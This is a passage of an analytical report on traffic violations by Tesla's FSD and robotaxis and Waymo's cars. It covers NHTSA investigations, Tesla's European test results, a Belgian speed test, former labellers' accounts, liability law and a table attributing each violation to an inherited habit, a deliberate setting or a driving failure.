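| 50% | 75 km/h | 125% more | 66 km/h |

FSD may react faster than a person, but that doesn't remove the difference. If the reaction time is half a second and the pedestrian steps out at the correspondingly shorter stopping distance, the car with a 10% offset still reaches the pedestrian at about 26 km/h. The cut from 50% to 10% therefore removed most but not all of the danger in this example.

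The safety council estimates that lowering average speed by just 1 km/h on all EU roads would save around 2,000 lives a year, according to speed-seminar conclusions published by the Global Road Safety Facility (2023). The same document reports that 35% to 75% of drivers exceed the limit on urban roads, depending on the country. A car that matches urban traffic will therefore often speed on the kind of road where it is most likely to encounter pedestrians.

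A developer's choice also applies to every car that runs its software. By June 2026, nearly 40,000 Teslas in the Netherlands had driven about 24 million kilometres with FSD since its approval, according to RDW. Individual drivers choose their own speeds, and some slow down after a fine or a scare, but a software default applies on every street until someone changes it. The public can also benefit from this, since one update can slow tens of thousands of cars.

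Matching the speed of surrounding traffic creates a further problem as automated cars become more common. One car that does this has almost no effect on traffic, but if half the cars on a road do it, they help maintain the speed they are measuring, and a driver who slows down has less influence on the average. The Swedish Transport Administration's objection to a system that "systematically" exceeds the limit makes most sense as a worry that automated cars could turn a common violation into the norm.

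Strict obedience is not necessarily the safest choice in every situation. The evidence favours obeying a correctly detected limit on city streets, where pedestrians are present and matching traffic has little benefit. The evidence is less decisive on fast roads, where exceeding the limit slightly may do little harm. Tesla's collision statistics can't show whether strict obedience is safer, because they compare FSD with manual driving, not with a version of FSD that keeps to the limit.

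### Who is answerable when the car speeds

In the EU, the law classes systems of this kind as assistance to a human driver, however much of the driving they do, according to ETSC's *Briefing*. RDW describes the system as driver assistance and states that the driver remains responsible and must always stay in control. Denmark's road authority also holds the driver responsible for keeping to speed limits, and Estonia approved FSD despite concerns about speeding because the driver keeps ultimate responsibility, according to World Auto Forum's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns*.

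This division of responsibility is easy to defend for Speed Offset, because a driver who sets a 10% offset has chosen to speed. It is harder to defend for Contextual Max Speed, where the software raises the maximum, often because the detected limit is doubtful. The driver still gets the fine, but may have no better information about the correct limit than the car does.

The manufacturer can be held accountable in other ways. RDW can take measures against Tesla if the system proves unsafe, and it now requires safety reports monthly instead of yearly. People injured by a defective product can also sue its maker. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, explicitly includes software.

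In the United States, state traffic law generally holds the driver of a car with a Level 2 system responsible for speeding. NHTSA deals with the manufacturer through recalls, and injured people can bring product liability claims under state law. As RDW points out, American manufacturers certify their own vehicles and the regulator checks afterwards, whereas European authorities must approve a system first. The American rolling-stop feature was in use for 15 months before Tesla decided to disable it. Prior approval did not prevent a similar delay in Europe, where drivers could set the 50% offset for almost seven months.

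British law also holds the driver responsible for speeding with a driver-assistance system. But under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, when a car that the government has authorised as self-driving is driving itself, the person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for how it drives, and the authorised company is accountable to the regulator. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of "careful and competent human drivers", which is higher than that of the average driver in a training set. FSD (Supervised) requires constant human attention, so it doesn't qualify for the immunity.

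Since July 2026, California law has allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule, because there is no driver to fine. If a supervised Tesla in Mad Max mode breaks the same rule, the driver gets the ticket, even though Tesla designed the mode.

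## What driver-assistance systems and robotaxis do on the road

The main official record of traffic violations by FSD comes from NHTSA investigation PE25012, opened on 7 October 2025. It covers every Tesla equipped with FSD (Supervised) or the earlier FSD Beta, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. Most of the reports concern red-light and wrong-lane errors, which attentive drivers rarely make. They include very little about rolling stops and speeding, the habits a network is most likely to copy. Evidence on those habits comes mainly from Tesla's own tests, its former employees and a small Belgian road test.

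### Red lights and wrong lanes

NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that opened the case, lists 58 reports. Vehicle owners sent in 44 of them, and the other 14 came from the media and from crash reports that carmakers must file. Fourteen of the 58 involved crashes, which injured 23 people and killed nobody.

In 18 complaints and one media report, a Tesla did not stay stopped for a whole red light, did not stop fully, or did not detect or display the signal correctly. In six crash reports, the car ran a red light at a junction and then collided with other vehicles. Four of those crashes caused injuries.

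At least some of the cars appear to have stopped completely and then set off while the light was still red. They are unlikely to have copied this from human drivers, who hardly ever set off across the junction on red after stopping. The software may have mistaken another lane's green light for its own, or followed neighbouring traffic that had a green arrow, but NHTSA has not published a cause. Some complaints about cars that "failed to stop fully" could involve rolling right turns on red, which the cars could more plausibly have copied from people. NHTSA doesn't count those turns separately.

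Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland. NHTSA worked with the state's transportation authority and police, and concluded that the problem might be repeatable. The agency understands that Tesla has since taken action there. The repetition suggests that something about the junction causes the error, such as a signal that cameras easily misread. The system could also be copying human drivers, if most of them run the light there. Counting how often people run the light would be an inexpensive way to check, because imitation is a poor explanation if they rarely do.

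The other large group of reports involves driving on the wrong side of the road. In 18 complaints, two crash reports and two media reports, a Tesla entered opposing lanes during or after a turn, crossed a double yellow line while going straight, or tried to turn the wrong way into a road despite the signs. Six complaints, four crash reports and one media report describe cars that went straight from a turn-only lane or turned from a lane meant for going straight. Some complaints appear in more than one group, so adding these numbers together would count them more than once.

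NHTSA is mainly asking whether such manoeuvres happen too suddenly for the driver to prevent them. This helps explain why rolling stops are nearly absent. A car that creeps over the line at 4 mph surprises few people, and a driver who watches it slow for a stop sign has time to brake.

### Eighty reports and Tesla's answers

By 3 December 2025, the number of reports had risen to 80, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025): 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and four media reports. Electrek (2026) calls this a 60% rise in documented violations, but the increase from 58 to 80 is 38%, and most of the reports are allegations that NHTSA has not confirmed.

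Complaints can show that a type of error happens, but not how often. Like drivers' takeovers, they also undercount habits inherited from human drivers, because people rarely report a car for driving the way they do.

NHTSA asked Tesla for the miles driven each month with FSD engaged, which would let investigators calculate a rate per mile. For each crash, Tesla also had to provide a timeline starting 30 seconds before the first violation, including which signal the software detected, whether that was correct, whether it conflicted with the map, and what the car planned to do. If the software detected green when the light was red, the failure was in detection. If it correctly detected red and planned to go anyway, investigators would have to look at what the network had learned.

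Tesla took much longer to answer NHTSA than the original deadline of 19 January 2026 allowed. A week before that deadline, Tesla reported that it still had 8,313 records to review by hand and could process about 300 a day, according to NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026). The records came from a keyword search, and many were unrelated to traffic violations. Tesla also expected to work through only ten incidents a week for the detailed questions.

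NHTSA moved the deadline for most of the questions to 23 February, then granted a further partial extension on 20 February. On 4 March, NHTSA gave Tesla until 13 April to describe its internal tests and software changes.

The investigation was still active in late May, according to a Reuters report republished by Carrier Management. A limited search found no public version of Tesla's answers and no notice that NHTSA had closed or upgraded the case. Tesla may have answered confidentially. In a separate investigation of FSD in poor visibility, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep an entire response confidential, so the public file contains only NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

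### Tesla's test routes in Europe

Tesla's tests in Europe come closer to giving a rate. Between June and November 2025, safety drivers supervised FSD on fixed routes in Amsterdam, Munich, Barcelona, Rome, Paris and Copenhagen. Tesla scored each encounter with a sign, signal or other road feature as a separate test. FSD passed 92.9% of its stop-sign tests (2,516 of 2,707) and 97.5% of its traffic-light tests (33,178 of 34,024). Tesla recorded no safety-critical events.

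Tesla defines the task as stopping completely and yielding properly, but it scored whether the safety driver took over. The car could therefore fail for a reason other than a rolling stop, or pass without stopping completely. A slow roll lasts only a second or two, and a safety driver may notice it too late or consider it harmless. Tesla could settle this by publishing the share of approaches on which the car's speed reached zero.

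If the safety drivers did enforce full stops, at most about 7% of the tests were rolling stops. Roadside observers in North America found that 17% to 76% of vehicles failed to stop fully. Such a large difference would suggest that selected footage, later training or written rules had removed most of the human habit of rolling through stops from the version tested in Europe.

The 2,707 stop-sign tests probably come from a few dozen signs at most, because Tesla drove the same six routes 611 times in total, with an average of 4.4 tests per run. One awkward junction could therefore cause many of the 191 failures. Tesla's margin of error, from 91.9% to 93.9%, is probably too narrow because it treats repeated tests of the same sign as independent. In the daytime results, the pass rate ranges from 88.1% to 98.6% across what appear to be four different routes.

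The traffic-light results are easier to interpret. FSD failed at one light in 40, while drivers' own reports suggest that people run fewer than one red light in 100. Some of FSD's failures may have been other errors, such as hesitating on green. But a network that only copied people should not do much worse than they do, so the results suggest that FSD was making its own driving errors rather than copying human ones.

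The European runs also show that the American complaints are a poor measure of how often FSD fails. The runs covered about 14,200 miles, and FSD failed a traffic-light test about once every 17 miles. By the time of Tesla's dossier, owners had driven over 6.5 billion miles with FSD worldwide, or roughly 80 million miles for each of the 80 reports in the American investigation. The two rates measure different things, and Tesla deliberately filled its routes with difficult situations. But even a much fairer comparison would leave an enormous gap between how often safety drivers intervene and how often owners complain.

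### Speeding in Belgian 30 km/h zones

Johanna.be, a Belgian group that campaigns for pedestrians and cyclists, independently tested FSD over about 400 km during three days in July 2026. According to Claims Journal's *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), the car exceeded the limit on most of the 30 km/h road sections around Brussels and averaged 44 km/h. Tessier (2026) reports in *Tesla FSD épinglé par un test belge* that it exceeded the limit on 55% of these sections.

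Each of the three causes could produce an average of 44 km/h. British drivers usually speed on similar roads when traffic flows freely, so a network could have learned to speed from human drivers. In July, Tesla's European software still allowed the 50% offset, which is enough to reach 45 km/h. The article doesn't give the offset used in the test.

The car's screen gives better evidence of the cause. It showed that the software had recognised the 30 km/h signs, yet it often displayed a limit of 50 km/h. If the software took the limit to be 50 km/h, that would explain why the car drove at 44 without a human habit or an offset. The most likely cause is therefore a failure in the step that combines signs with other information, such as map data. This is not certain, because the displayed limit may not determine the network's speed.

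Tesla's own results look very different. On its fixed routes, FSD passed 649 of 652 tests in school zones and 196 of 199 in "living streets", where pedestrians have priority. Brussels was not one of the six cities, and the software may have changed between the two tests. Tesla's safety drivers may also not have considered moderate speeding a reason to take over, in which case a car could have passed a school-zone test while driving at 44 km/h.

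Johanna.be also filmed the car trying to overtake cyclists on streets where the law forbids it. The system may not have learned this local rule, may have copied human drivers who break it, or both. The group reported that the car was otherwise cautious and courteous around pedestrians and cyclists, and often yielded to them voluntarily. This praise makes the group's criticism more credible, but three days of driving in one area are not enough to estimate how often the car speeds across Europe.

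The Belgian test measured speed, not full stops, and a limited search found no independent measurement of how often FSD stops completely. Measuring this would be fairly easy. If the car stopped fully at 93% of signs, 400 approaches to different signs would be enough to estimate the rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. The testers would need to record the car's speed, note whether other traffic was present, and leave the pedals alone unless there was danger.

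### What Tesla's labellers saw

Reuters interviewed nine former Tesla data labellers and a former engineer for its investigation, published in Carrier Management. Five of them said FSD clips regularly showed speeding and that engineers and others higher up treated it as a low priority. One said labellers regularly saw cars going 20 to 30 mph over the limit after Tesla introduced Mad Max mode. Another described a car driving at 60 mph in a 25 mph zone. Reuters did not see the clips, and Tesla did not respond to its detailed questions.

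Several former employees described the same speeding, which is good evidence that people inside Tesla knew about it. Their accounts are weak evidence of how common it is, because Tesla assigned the clips that labellers saw, presumably many of them because something had gone wrong.

A network that copied the typical American driver would exceed the speed limit only slightly, so speeds 20 to 30 mph over the limit after the launch of a faster mode point to a deliberate setting, even if Tesla created the mode by training on fast drivers. The car going 60 mph in a 25 mph zone is harder to explain. The system may have had the wrong speed limit, or the driver may have pressed the accelerator.

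Former employees also said that Tesla often started new projects after news reports or social media posts showed FSD making mistakes. Work on railway crossings, for instance, followed news reports of Teslas failing to stop at them. Setting priorities this way favours dramatic errors, so the most common violations, such as driving slightly over the limit, may get the least attention.

Drivers sometimes blame the software when the police stop them. TechRadar's *'I wasn’t driving. I had Autopilot on'* (2026) describes a Tesla stopped in Parker, Colorado, for travelling at 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. The driver's claim that Autopilot was on doesn't establish whether FSD was on, which mode it was in, or whether anyone pressed the accelerator. Without the car's records, speeding tickets are poor evidence about the software.

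### Robotaxis near schools

In September 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits in active school zones. The evidence is three linked videos. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) lists four incidents and no crashes or injuries, and estimates the affected fleet at 1,000 vehicles. NHTSA opened a file on 9 October to decide whether to investigate, so it has not yet found that the cars speed near schools. According to Lambert's *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones* (2026), the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to grant or deny the petition.

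Lambert suspects that the fleet estimate includes some vehicles that are registered for the service but not in use. In June, volunteers who track the taxis found only a few dozen active cars in Austin, Dallas and Houston. Three videos aren't enough to calculate a rate without the number of school-zone trips, whatever the size of the fleet.

If the videos are accurate, the speeding could be easier to attribute to the software than speeding in a customer's car, because nobody is at the wheel to press the accelerator, although remote staff can still intervene. The cause would still be unclear. A school-zone limit often applies only at certain times or while lights are flashing, so a car may treat an active zone as inactive. It may also match drivers who ignore the lower limit. To tell which happened, investigators would need to know what limit the software had determined at the time.

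Lambert notes that videos from Austin also showed Tesla's taxis exceeding speed limits when the service started in June 2025. Tesla had prepared unusually well for these streets. According to the former employees cited in Carrier Management, staff filmed the service area for months beforehand, and labellers marked its traffic lights, road signs and other features. Unfamiliarity with the streets is therefore a less convincing explanation for speeding there than it would be elsewhere.

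#### Waymo's design and the school-bus cases

Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, maps a city in detail before starting service there, and its cars use lidar and radar as well as cameras. Tesla relies on cameras, and Musk has called Waymo's local approach fragile. The preparations in Austin suggest that the two taxi services differ less on mapping than Musk's remarks imply.

A detailed map can record where a stop line is, so a runtime check can enforce a full stop even if a truck hides the sign. This should reduce driving failures, but it does not rule out inherited habits. Waymo's researchers have also trained policies on human driving, and a map prevents rolling stops only if the software uses it to require full ones.

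Waymo's cars still break traffic rules. NHTSA opened an investigation in late 2025 into incidents in which the cars failed to slow fully or stop for school buses, and the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own several months later. Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that the problem also led to recalls.

Tesla has had trouble with the same situation. Five former employees told Reuters that specific teams worked on FSD's difficulty in recognising school buses, and two said they had seen clips similar to public videos of Teslas failing to stop for them. A school bus's stop sign is unusual because it folds out from a vehicle and applies only while children are getting on or off. Two companies with very different sensors and maps had difficulty with it, so the cause is more likely a failure to handle the situation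 than a habit copied from Tesla's customers, though this is not conclusive because both companies have used human driving in training.

If Waymo's cars start to merge or pull out more assertively, a passenger can't tell whether engineers chose that change or the network learned it from people. Assertive driving can also be lawful, so it is poor evidence of an inherited habit. The American and European findings may not apply to Chinese systems. Li Auto trains on driving by Chinese owners whom it selects partly for smoothness, and those drivers may have different habits on different roads.

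### Crashes and crash rates

A fatal crash in New Jersey shows how hard it can be to link a violation to FSD. On 6 July 2025, a Tesla Model 3 failed to stop at a stop sign in Buena Vista Township and hit a Honda Civic that was turning left, killing the Civic's 82-year-old driver. Tesla told NHTSA that the car's driver-assistance system was "Verified Engaged", according to *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* (Lambert, 2026). But the company redacted part of the record, so the public can't tell whether the car was using FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's simpler system for highways.

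If the car was using Autopilot, the crash provides no evidence about what an end-to-end network learned from people at stop signs. Even if it was using FSD, the software may have failed to detect the sign rather than copied a human habit.

Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, report further cases with redacted records. Carmakers must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact, so a report doesn't prove that the software was in control at impact. In a fatal crash in Texas, the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*.

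The cause is clearer in nine crashes that NHTSA is investigating separately. According to Electrek (2026), FSD was on in each, and sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded its camera images. One crash was fatal and another caused injury. These look like driving failures rather than habits copied from people, because people usually slow down when they cannot see well, and copying them would make the car more cautious.

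#### Tesla's safety comparisons

Tesla executives have claimed that FSD is up to ten times safer than human drivers. Reuters found that the company had compared Tesla crashes in which an airbag opened with a federal rate for all crashes that required a tow truck, many of which are less severe. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, repeated the comparison using only airbag crashes for both groups. FSD's advantage fell from ten times as many miles between crashes to about three times as many.

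Benedetti did not conclude that FSD is three times safer. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, compared with 12.8 years for the average vehicle in the United States, and newer cars of many makes have better safety equipment. FSD also drives mostly on highways, where crashes are less frequent. Drivers can switch it off when traffic becomes difficult, and Tesla doesn't count a crash if the driver switched FSD off more than five seconds beforehand.

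The comparison in the European dossier is better because it is between FSD and people driving Teslas with active safety features on the same class of road, which largely removes the problem of comparing new cars with old ones. Tesla reports 40% to 69% fewer major collisions with FSD. It acknowledges that it did not control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, so drivers' choice of when to use FSD could still explain part of the difference.

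Even a perfect crash comparison would not measure whether the car obeys the law. Tesla reports about 0.6 major collisions per million miles driven with FSD on local roads. A car that passed one stop sign per mile would pass a million signs for every 0.6 major collisions. It could roll through nearly all of them with little effect on its crash rate, especially if it did so only when the junction was clear.

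Reuters found that Waymo's safety studies are more careful. They compare driverless cars with human-driven cars in the same cities and adjust for road type. But they too count crashes, not rolling stops or miles driven over the speed limit.

Federal crash reports omit the number of vehicles, the miles driven, and violations that don't lead to a crash. In a letter published by Senator Markey's office (2026), Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to require all of this information. If NHTSA agreed, researchers could calculate violations per mile from a public source for the first time. Companies would still need to use the same definition of a violation, or the company with the strictest definition would appear to have the worst record.

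### Classifying the violations

The table gives the most likely cause of each type of violation. The confidence column describes how well the evidence supports that cause, not how serious the violation is.

| Violation | Most likely cause | Confidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla's rolling stops from 2020 to 2022 | Deliberate setting | Very high | Tesla described the feature and its conditions in a recall report |
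| FSD's rolling stop in Palo Alto in 2023 | Inherited habit | Moderate | Tesla's software chief said that people in the data rarely stopped fully |
| Failed stop-sign tests in Europe | Unknown | None | Tesla counted interventions without giving the reasons |
| Setting off at a red light after stopping | Driving failure | High | Attentive people hardly ever do this |
| Other red-light violations | Driving failure | Moderate | People run few lights, but some reports could involve rolling right turns |
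| Entering opposing lanes or driving the wrong way | Driving failure | High | The behaviour is very rare among people and gains them nothing |
| Using the wrong lane at a junction | Driving failure | Moderate | Misread markings or a late route change are likely, but people also do it |
| Exceeding the limit by 20 to 30 mph in Mad Max mode | Deliberate setting | Fairly high | The excess is far above normal human speeding, but the clips are not public |
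| Exceeding the limit slightly in the United States | Inherited habit and deliberate setting | Moderate | Most people do it, and Tesla's modes allow it |
| Speeding in Belgian 30 km/h zones | Driving failure | Moderate | The screen often showed a limit of 50 km/h |
| Alleged robotaxi speeding near schools | Unknown | None | NHTSA has not decided whether to investigate |
| Failing to stop for school buses | Driving failure | Moderate | Waymo and Tesla both have the problem despite different designs |

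Red-light running could move to a different category if NHTSA published the timelines it requested. If the timelines showed that the software correctly detected a red light in most of the crashes and planned to continue, misperception would be ruled out in those cases. Investigators should then compare the car's behaviour with human driving at the same junctions. A more ordinary planning fault would still be possible, because a network can detect a light correctly and give it too little weight.

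The Palo Alto rolling stop remains the best public example of an inherited habit, but it is one stop by an early version of the software. Tesla has since trained several new versions, and its European results suggest that at least one of them stops more reliably. The 2023 explanation may not apply to a rolling stop in version 15. Even if Tesla reduced the habit in training, its cars could still miss signs or stop beyond the line.

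Slight speeding can be both copied and deliberate, if engineers know about the habit and leave it in place. The former labellers' accounts suggest this happened at Tesla. The company could test how much of the speeding comes from copying by setting the target speed to the legal limit and measuring how often the car still exceeds it.
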